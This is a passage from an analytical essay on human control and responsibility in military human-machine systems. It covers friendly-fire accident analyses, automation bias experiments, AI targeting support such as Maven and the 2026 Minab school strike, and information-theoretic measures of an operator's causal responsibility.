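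These facts explain the mistaken identification better than they explain the decision to fire. The lead pilot made no second pass, did not consult the airborne commander as the rules required, and treated "tally two" as confirmation, although the wingman later testified that it meant only that he saw two helicopters. There was no emergency, because the helicopters had flown less than fourteen miles after the first radar contact and posed no real threat to a fighter. The pilots may have misunderstood the rules, or they may have wanted a victory before F-16s from a rival group arrived. Leveson reports both possibilities and concludes that nobody can establish the motive.

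The Black Hawk pilots were following instructions when they stayed on the wrong radio frequency, though the official chain of events makes them look careless. The task force commander had accepted the arrangement as a safety measure because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. F-15 pilots were supposed to switch to an ordinary radio mode for aircraft without that equipment, but the list of such aircraft left out Black Hawks. The helicopters were also sending the wrong IFF code for the zone. For about two years, the Army had received a version of the daily orders that did not mention the zone's separate code.

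Aboard the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on the way to the zone and another handled those inside it. Controllers had stopped handing over helicopters because most crossed the boundary only briefly. This saved effort and seemed safe until a flight went further into the zone. The Black Hawk pilots reported that they were going from "Whiskey" to "Lima", but the controller did not know which towns these code names meant and did not look them up. When the helicopters faded from radar behind the mountains, a surveillance officer placed an arrow at their last position on the senior director's screen. The director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after a minute. It was the crew's first day together, and they had done one simulator session instead of two. Two instructors were aboard to help them, but one was taking a break and the other was asleep.

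Task force headquarters had the missing information, because the commander had approved the flight the day before and an update that evening had named its destinations. The Army had told the commander's staff, but the news never reached the Air Force headquarters. A reorganisation in 1991 had removed the person who coordinated the two, and nobody had taken over the job. An F-16 squadron collected the helicopter schedules on its own initiative because its pilots flew low and might meet the helicopters, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not. The task force commander flew with the F-16 squadron and often rode in the helicopters, and so repeatedly saw first-hand signs that the arrangements worked.

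### What the analysis adds to the official findings

Defence Secretary William Perry summed up the official investigation in four points: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew did not intervene, the task force had not integrated helicopter flights into its operations, and the IFF systems failed. The third point concerns the organisation, so the contrast with STAMP is less sharp than Leveson makes it. Her analysis mainly adds reasons, such as the AWACS crews' lack of a procedure for handling helicopters. That reason suggests writing a procedure, whereas the official finding that the crew did not intervene suggests better discipline or new controllers. After the accident, the Air Force required controllers to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters, and the Army fitted new radios and painted white strips on the rotor blades.

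STAMP gave Leveson a reason to ask why the pilots were on that frequency, but the answer had to come from other sources. The official report, a congressional audit and a detailed book by the scholar Scott Snook all omitted the exception about radio frequencies. Leveson found it in a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter Laura died in one of the helicopters, and acknowledges that the fuller analysis was possible only because people outside the military kept investigating.

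### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado was diving towards its base, and its path matched criteria broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Royal Air Force investigators concluded that its IFF equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, which the cockpit might not have displayed.

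McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied CAST to the case. The software and the battery's crew both acted as controllers, and they shared a false model of the sky because the crew took theirs largely from the software, which they had been trained to trust. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the rules allowed them to do so in self-defence. The equipment that would have linked them to headquarters was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. They had also not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF query, so they had only one electronic means of recognising a friendly aircraft.

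The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that designers had built Patriot to withstand heavy missile attacks. In the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If, hypothetically, the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so about three in ten alarms would have been false. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, operators who trust the alarms as much as they would in a heavy missile attack could shoot down their own side's aircraft.

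Most of McCarthy's findings repeat those of the British investigators, who had criticised the classification criteria, the missing data link, the crew's training and the aircraft's route. McCarthy adds more about decisions higher up the chain of command. Commanders knowingly let the battery operate without its data link because troops nearby needed protection, and nobody arranged an independent check of the IFF codes. The analysis is weakest at the highest levels of command. Liaison officers already connected the air and land commands, and McCarthy infers that they were ineffective but cannot say why, since the thesis relies on two public reports. The thesis also counts the Tornado's IFF fault as part of a gradual drift towards danger, although a power failure may have been sudden. McCarthy may have identified drift here because the CAST procedure includes a step for finding it.

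### The missing number on the *Vincennes*

The case of the *Vincennes* shows how a design office can contribute to a mistake made in battle years later. Because the ship's display left out how fast the Iranian airliner's altitude was changing, an operator had to calculate

rate of change = (later altitude − earlier altitude) / time between readings

If the altitude readings were 9,000 feet and, twenty seconds later, 10,000 feet, the aircraft was climbing at 50 feet a second. An operator who remembered them in the wrong order would calculate a descent at the same rate and report that the aircraft was descending.

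In STAMP's terms, the feedback did not keep the crew's process model accurate. An official finding of human error under stress is compatible with this, but it identifies nothing for engineers to change except the people. If investigators included the ship's development in the control structure, they would come to the proposal to display the rate, and to whoever left it out. They would ask whether designers had tested the display with operators under pressure and whether earlier crews had complained.

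### Rival methods and the analyst's choices

Jens Rasmussen and the Swedish researcher Inge Svedung developed AcciMap, a diagram that arranges an accident's causes in levels, from government down to the physical events, and connects them with arrows. In an AcciMap of the Black Hawk case, arrows could link the 1991 reorganisation to the missing flight details, and those to the pilots' belief that they were alone. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel devised the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts describe the activities that make up normal work. They record each activity's inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then look for ways in which ordinary variations could combine. For the Black Hawk case, they might begin with how controllers handled helicopters on days when nothing went wrong.

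Leveson argues that Rasmussen and Svedung's model loses some of the benefit of a systems approach because it keeps chains of events at every level. She is judging a rival to her own method, CAST, which also includes a step for listing events. In practice, the methods differ in what they prompt people to look for. STAMP directs attention to feedback and false beliefs, so it helps explain the task force commander's misplaced confidence. An AcciMap shows more directly how one decision led to another, and FRAM is useful where everybody was doing the job in the usual way. A good test of the methods would be to give several teams the same evidence and see whether those using the same method reached the same findings.

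Agreement between teams matters because STAMP leaves analysts to decide where the control structure ends and how to word each constraint. Analysts working after an accident know which constraint they need. "Pilots must know who is in the no-fly zone at all times" sounds obvious once two friendly helicopters have been shot down, but the F-15 pilots could not have met it with the information they had. Hindsight also makes a one-second friendly IFF signal seem a clear warning to a reader who knows who was aboard, but the pilot saw it followed by several seconds without one.

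Leveson expects to find contributions to an accident at every level of a system, and an analyst with that expectation will probably find some. The results do not show which mattered most. An Air Force official said that investigations of the shootdown identified more than 130 mistakes, but a list of mistakes does not show whether correcting any one of them would have saved the helicopters.

### Explaining an accident and blaming someone for it

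Leveson writes, "Blame is not an engineering concept; it is a legal or moral one." Someone who wants to assign blame can stop after finding a suitable person, but preventing the next accident requires looking for further causes. Leveson therefore built STAMP to explain accidents, and says it will probably be of little use in lawsuits.

The method cannot identify who is culpable because it describes innocent and guilty people in the same terms. For example, the Black Hawk pilots and the AWACS controller both had inaccurate process models, the pilots because their orders omitted a code and the controller partly because he did not look up a place name. Blame depends on what each of them should have known and could reasonably have done, and a control structure contains no standard for deciding that. A safety constraint also differs from a duty, since people can violate a constraint that they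 had no means of meeting.

The analysis is still useful evidence for or against blaming someone. It largely clears the Black Hawk pilots of blame over the radio frequency. It strengthens the case against the lead F-15 pilot, because it shows that he had time to ask the airborne commander. A week before the accident, after a similar incident, F-15 pilots had received an order stressing that they must report to that commander. To blame the pilot, one would still have to establish that he had received and understood the order.

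Several officers received reprimands, but only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him. Leveson observes that the more one knows about an accident, the harder it is to find one person responsible. This is true of sole responsibility, but many people can still each be at fault. Jens Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented the apparent root cause of an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later. Even if that is right, a pilot who fires without a proper check is no less at fault because another pilot might later have done the same.

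Leveson sometimes blames people too. Controllers said in their defence that the helicopter pilots should have known what they were doing, and she calls this "simply an abdication of responsibility". Her moral judgement may be fair, but it doesn't follow from any step of the method.

The threat of punishment can damage the evidence that safety investigators need. The F-15 pilots' accounts changed within a week, as they faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and Leveson treats their later statements with caution. This is a good reason to separate safety investigations from criminal ones. But Piper learned about the radio exception by attending the public hearings and the trial, so a process meant to assign blame also helped explain the accident.

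## How much control does a person who relies on the machine have?

The crew of the Patriot battery in Kuwait had the authority to hold fire, but its information about what was in the sky came from the software it was supposed to check. A person in that position is in the loop but may control very little. If people and machines are to share control of a weapon, the person who receives the machine's output needs to be able to do something useful with it.

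### What an operator needs

Operators control a machine's action to the extent that their own judgement can change it. For that they need all of the following:

- **Time** to look, think and act before the action becomes irreversible.
- **Information** about the case in front of them, such as a recent image of the vehicle.
- **Understanding** of what the machine can do and where it tends to fail.
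- **Authority** to stop or change the action.
- **A real alternative**, meaning something else they can do at a cost they can bear.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, name time, information and awareness of the situation as conditions of control, and add expertise when they describe how to test for control. Authority and alternatives also matter because a person may see exactly what is happening and have no other option, like the button-presser in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example.

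Having more of one condition rarely makes up for lacking another. An operator with an hour to spare still cannot tell a lorry from a missile launcher in a blurred image. An operator's authority can also be mostly formal. Suppose the drone unit's headquarters lets its operator reject any vehicle that the software flags, but asks for a written reason for each rejection and none for an approval. An operator with forty vehicles an hour to review will soon learn that approving is easier.

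Campaigners have begun to demand these conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urges Congress to require that whoever approves a target has "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to keep the speed and scale of military systems within "the cognitive capacities of users". The drone unit's overloaded operator shows why scale matters as well as speed.

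### Patterns of human-machine teaming

Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, start from the rule that people must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. They allow a machine to carry out a moral decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does.

People can make moral decisions beforehand ("prior control") or as the problem arises ("realtime control"). Prior control leaves more time to think, but people know less about the circumstances. With realtime control, the facts are available if the machine passes them on, but there may be no time to weigh them. Van Diggelen and colleagues generally favour making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and leaving room for late corrections. They describe reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines, which they call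 team design patterns. The main patterns appear below, each with the weakness that seems most likely.

| Pattern | Division of work | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint decision | The machine advises, for example by estimating harm to civilians, and a person decides | The person follows all the advice or ignores all of it |
| Takeover | The machine works alone until a person notices a moral problem and steps in | The person notices too late |
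| Prior limits | People settle the moral question before the mission, and the machine keeps to their answer | Circumstances change |
| Prior limits with a last look | People set limits and also confirm the action just before it happens | The last look becomes a formality |
| Machine alarm | The machine recognises a moral problem and hands it to a person | The machine misses the problem |
| Artificial moral agent | The machine makes the moral decision | No person decides the case |

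A surveillance drone could fit several of these patterns. Its operator might watch the images and send the drone higher when civilians appear, to protect their privacy. Before take-off, planners might instead forbid low flights over civilians. A drone with an alarm would detect civilians and alert the operator, who would decide what to do. The operator would not have to watch for hours, but their control would depend on the detector.

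The patterns rely on a division between moral and non-moral tasks that is hard to maintain. Van Diggelen and colleagues say their rule excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. But they also point out that software that only labels contacts as friendly or hostile can lead someone further down the chain to use force. The drone unit's software influences every strike because it selects which vehicles the operator examines and presents them as suspects. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost all decision support in targeting. A more workable version would allow the machine to influence a decision as long as the person can detect and correct a wrong influence.

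Some settings may suit no pattern, so Van Diggelen and colleagues propose defining a "moral operational design domain" for each system, the set of conditions in which its behaviour is morally acceptable. It is acceptable for the naval gun Goalkeeper to fire by itself at fast incoming missiles on open water. The set may be empty for a very destructive and unpredictable weapon, which amounts to a ban.

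### Testing whether people have control

Before building anything, designers who follow this method work with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to write scenarios, including some in which things go wrong. For each scenario, they ask who decides, what that person knows and how much time there is. They then test a design in the laboratory with three measures. First, they use questionnaires and interviews to find out whether participants felt in control. Second, they assess "moral ability", which covers whether participants had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well. Third, they ask participants afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically acceptable.

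Keeping the measures separate is useful because a smooth display can make someone feel in control of a system that gives them false information. Participants can also approve of a decision afterwards because they never learned what the machine left out.

Van Diggelen and colleagues tested part of the method for the Dutch defence ministry with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. In their scenario, an explosion damages a block of flats, and one team looks for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence about possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Eight real soldiers walked through a virtual scene on a treadmill. Several wanted control without having to approve large numbers of robot actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, and they worried about telling friend from foe.

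The designers responded by adding a requirement to limit communication and suggested relying more on prior control. That would reduce the workload, but it would not help when a robot inside a building meets something nobody planned for. The trial had eight participants and did not compare the design with another, so it can inform early design but cannot show that one pattern gives people more control than another.

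### Failures between a person and a machine

A human-machine team can fail even when the software meets its specification and the operator is competent, because something can go wrong when one passes information to the other. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) presents a five-step method for looking for such failures during design. "Left shifting" is engineers' slang for doing a task earlier in the life cycle.

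1. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes. Each lane follows a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the two cycles may run at very different speeds.
2. They mark every point where one side passes something to the other.
3. They apply general lists of failures to each of these points.
4. They restate each general failure in terms of the particular job.
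5. They trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues suggest two "lenses" for the third step. One compares what the designer intended with what the user does, and classifies the result as use, misuse, abuse or disuse. The other is a set of questions about the machine's output, which the drone unit can illustrate.

| Property | Question | Possible failure in the drone unit |
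|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | The software flags many farm lorries as military |
| Bias | Do the mistakes follow a pattern? | Most of the mistakes involve one make of van |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | The same image receives two different ratings |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A shadow moves and the flag disappears |
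| Uncertainty | Does the output reflect doubt about the input? | Blurred and sharp images produce identical red boxes |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | Results collapse in the first snow |

Larwood and colleagues' own example is a fictional air traffic control assistant that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which an overloaded controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. If the controller repeatedly cannot understand the assistant's recommendations in time, they may ignore the assistant altogether (disuse) or accept its recommendations without understanding them (misuse). Tracing the problem back, the analysts find that the assistant may have received data at the edge of what its designers planned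 for, or that its recommended sequence may change with every small update.

Tracing is the most valuable step for questions of responsibility. The word "misuse" suggests the user is at fault, but here the user's behaviour began with an unstable recommendation. The method is still young. Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing and have yet to develop a lens for timing, and nobody has shown that teams who use the method find more failures than teams who do not.

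One remedy they suggest is to monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. An operator might accept every recommendation because the software is excellent or because the operator has stopped looking. An armed force could find out which by setting the software to mislabel a few vehicles during exercises and checking whether the operator notices.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves trust. Researchers often cite the *Vincennes* as an example of it because the crew disregarded correct data.

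In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both tendencies in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also described some advisers to participants as more competent than others.

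Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while people with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. People's choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. The overreliance among people with a little knowledge could mean that a short briefing is worse than none, if it gives operators confidence before they have learned the software's limits. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training, so this inference is uncertain.

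Findings about the public may not hold for soldiers, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test for a very small amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' use of advice was less distorted, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

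The result counts against the idea that military habits of obedience make people defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that West Point's teaching caused the difference. The public had answered by mid-2023, while the cadets answered after two more years in which everyone gained experience with AI, and Horowitz and Kahn say that experience changes how people respond. The samples are modest, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups of this size would be about seven percentage points if each person had given a single yes-or-no answer. The study also did not test how cadets identify aircraft after a night without sleep, when they know that people would die if they were wrong.

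Kahn and colleagues regard automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training. They also report that people make more errors from automation bias when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, which makes training harder. An operator who has seen the software succeed many times has little practical reason to check the next result carefully.

Even perfectly calibrated trust does not guarantee control. Suppose a drone operator working alone classifies 70 vehicles in 100 correctly, the software classifies 90 correctly, and their errors are independent. There are only two possible answers, military or civilian. The number of vehicles on which they disagree is then

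100 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 27 + 7 = 34

The software is right in 27 of these cases and the operator in 7. An operator who cannot tell which 7 those are should accept the software's answer every time. The team then gets 90 right, the same number as the software would alone, so the operator has acted sensibly but contributed nothing. The ResQu experiments are an attempt to measure the operator's contribution.

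The operator becomes useful when they have information the software lacks. If a second camera reveals five of the seven mistakes, the team gets 95 right. If the operator and the software both rely on the same old record, their errors are no longer independent, and their agreement is weak evidence that the record is correct.

### Decision support in Gaza

Kahn and colleagues describe two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that Israel's forces have used to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Accounts differ on how carefully people reviewed the recommendations. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers sometimes spent only seconds on a person Lavender had listed. Israel's military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Citing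 later reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

Both versions depend heavily on what insiders told journalists, and outsiders cannot inspect the review logs. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the case would still be serious, but responsibility would lie less with hurried reviewers and more with the commanders who chose how much doubt to tolerate, as in the drone unit. Investigators would need to know how much doubt the commanders accepted and how long each review took.

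### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175, many of them children.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and a formal investigation had begun. Satellite images and verified videos assembled by The New York Times (2026) support the same conclusion. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the newspaper also reported that officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. But President Trump said in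 June, "I don't think it was us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), so the public knows of the findings only through leaks.

The leaks describe several failures in handling intelligence. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was in a system that did not exchange data with other systems, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three people told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

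It is much less clear whether AI contributed. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that in earlier use, about twenty people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. People therefore had many decisions to make, but these figures do not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target or that anyone hurried the decision.

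In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause of the school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have checked it again one or two days before the strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it was unclear whether anyone did. Much of this account describes normal practice, which may have broken down in this case.

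In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old images among the causes of a US strike on an Iranian primary school. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) traces the report to Bloomberg and also lists staffing cuts among the causes, so its headline is more definite than the findings.

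The March and September accounts can both be true. People failed to update the record, and others may then have taken the absence of a warning to mean it was current. That would be an error of omission. In Larwood and colleagues' terms, it would also be misuse if Maven's designers never meant it to check the age of intelligence. Whether the staff were at fault depends on what their training, their superiors and the supplier had led them to expect.

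The leaks also do not establish that the school would have survived without Maven. Old records can mislead people even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed outdated maps and databases. To show that reliance on Maven made a difference at Minab, investigators would need evidence that someone skipped a check they would otherwise have made. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, all members of Congress, requested this kind of information when they asked the Pentagon whether, and at what point, human review applied to any use of AI in the campaign.

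*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington, three days before the September reports appeared, warned that human approval might not ensure control. This appears to be the hearing for which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and research institutes. An approver without time or independent information has little control in any campaign, so the warning holds regardless of what happened at Minab. It also concerns a growing number of people. That same month, a Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

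### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

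One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed whether the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. The operators made mistakes, but the light's designers had made one of them very likely. Van Diggelen and colleagues give a simpler example, a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. If the car then crashes, the driver formally has control but has had no time to use it.

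Not everyone at the end of a chain is in a crumple zone. The lead F-15 pilot over Iraq had time to check before firing, so blaming him does not simply protect the organisation. The drone operator who pressed "abort" too late to save the cyclist is a better example of someone in a crumple zone, because other people had added the second drone without a new trial.

At Minab, much depends on the person who gave the final approval, whom the public cannot identify. Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven. Amnesty International USA criticised the company's chief executive for pointing to an unnamed human who makes the final targeting decisions while admitting that he did not know whether or how the military had used the software to select targets. If the approver saw what looked like a valid military target and no warning, they had authority but lacked the crucial fact. Blaming them alone would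 overlook whoever kept the analyst's note in a separate system.

People can also blame the machine. If the public had accepted in March that AI chose the school, it would have had less reason to ask about the warnings that, according to CNN, senior officials ignored. If CNN's account is accurate, those officials had a reason to doubt the data and the power to order another check before anyone loaded the coordinates, both of which the final approver probably lacked.

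## Can a person's causal share in an outcome be measured?

Showing that an operator is in a moral crumple zone requires showing how little influence the operator had, and two measures could help. ResQu, short for "responsibility quantification", uses information theory to estimate how much of what an operator does cannot be predicted from the machine's output. The degree of responsibility uses equations of cause and effect to calculate how close one person's act came to deciding a particular outcome. Despite their names, both measure only causal responsibility.

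### Entropy and the ResQu score

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a guess of "heads" is usually right, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's comparative responsibility as

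Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the person and machine produce together, and Y is everything the machine senses, works out and recommends. The score is 0 if Y completely determines Z, and 1 if Z is independent of Y.

Suppose a machine recommends "attack" and "hold" equally often. The operator has the final word and follows each recommendation 90 per cent of the time. Attacks and holds are then equally common, so H(Z) is one bit. The uncertainty that remains after the recommendation is

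H(Z|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

and the score is 0.47. If the operator follows the machine 99 per cent of the time, it falls to about 0.08.

The score of 0.47 is higher than the fraction of decisions that the operator changed, which is only 0.1, because someone who sees only the recommendations can't tell which ones the operator will reject.

The formula assigns all the remaining uncertainty to the person, which is correct only if the equipment adds none. If a faulty radio lost one command in ten at random, the formula would attribute the result to the operator. The formula also requires people and machines to behave in a stable way that long observation would reveal, which isn't true of an operator who is learning or getting tired. The score is an average over many decisions, so it does not describe any one strike, though researchers have since extended the approach to single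 past events.

### An autonomous weapon in the model

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that finds objects, classifies each as a target or a non-target, and can attack. An operator makes the final choice and can also attack objects it has classified as non-targets.

Sensitivity measures how well the operator and the machine each distinguish targets from non-targets. In this model, every object gives a reading, and targets tend to give higher readings. Sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a sensitivity of 1 correctly classifies 69 per cent of targets and the same share of non-targets. With a sensitivity of 2.3, the figure is 87 per cent for each.

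In the example, one object in five is a target. The operator and the machine detect unrelated features of each object, such as its appearance and its radar signature, and use the same values for hits and mistakes. The operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. These assumptions give the following scores.

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's score |
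|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, and both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

The operator's score is lower when the operator and the machine are equally good than when they are equally poor, because even someone with good judgement benefits from using a good machine's advice.

In the example, sparing a non-target counts two-thirds as much as hitting a target. That is an odd choice for a weapon that might be used near civilians, but Douer and Meyer report that other values give the same pattern as long as the operator and the machine's designers share them. If they disagree, the operator should rely less on the machine. Even when the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's score rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent once their thresholds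 for attacking differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who cares much more about civilians than the designers did therefore has a good reason to overrule a more sensitive machine.

The model gives the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, since in both cases the operator chooses between attacking and holding. But the model leaves out time. If an operator on the loop has no time to react, the attack proceeds, and the model treats the operator's inaction as a choice.

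Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading, because the human may contribute very little. Their model supports this where the machine judges much better than the person. They also expect future weapons to surpass people at telling combatants from civilians, but the model cannot confirm that forecast, because its users have to supply the sensitivity values.

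### Three laboratory tests

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle, and taller rectangles were more likely to represent defective items. A red or green light showed whether the machine had classified the item as defective. The student then accepted or rejected the item and learned at once whether the choice was correct.

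The experimenters controlled how well students could tell good items from defective ones by changing how much the heights of the two kinds overlapped. Half the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Each student did 100 trials with a poor machine, which had a sensitivity of 1, and 100 with a good machine, which had a sensitivity of 2.3.

| Student's own judgement | Machine | Predicted score | Measured score |
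|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The largest error came from students with poor judgement who had a good machine. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. Although they scored higher for responsibility, their decisions were only about as accurate as those of a detector with a sensitivity of 2.0. The machine's sensitivity was 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the light every time.

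In a second experiment, 30 students with poor judgement used two good machines. One had a very cautious threshold and showed red for 99.6 per cent of defective items, but also for 65 per cent of sound ones. The model predicts that people should rely on this machine much less than on the ordinary good machine, and the students did. Their score was 85 per cent, against a predicted 73. With the ordinary machine, the predicted score was again 12 per cent, and the students scored 43.

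Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.98, so the model orders the conditions well. But a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far from the measurements, as they were in the two conditions that combined poor judges with a good machine and a matching threshold. Those two conditions most closely resemble the situation of an operator who supervises a superior weapon.

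The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale by answering questions about how much they had relied on the machine and whether they could have managed without it. These ratings correlated closely with the measured scores (0.94 across the six conditions). However, the ratings were influenced more by how good the students thought the machine was than by their measured contribution.

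Douer and Meyer also asked participants whether a person who used the machine "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, students with poor judgement and a good machine rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7, but gave this statement 4.3. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. But rescaling removes the difference in level, which may reflect a belief among the students that a person can remain responsible for a task while contributing little to it. The different wording of the questions could also explain the difference.

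An outsider might judge the operator's contribution differently from the operator. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 pairs of students did the same task, with one working and the other watching. All the workers had poor judgement. Their measured scores were 81 per cent with the poor machine and 49 per cent with the good one, against predictions of 69 and 12. The workers rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor machine and 2.5 with the good one. The observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so their ratings changed less between machines. In an earlier study of a factory control room, the same researchers found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified.

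All three experiments used students, mostly from engineering, who received immediate feedback and had no lives at stake. The operator of the drone unit described earlier might never learn that a vehicle was civilian. Without such feedback, people may be much worse at judging how much they contribute.

### The fewest changes that would matter

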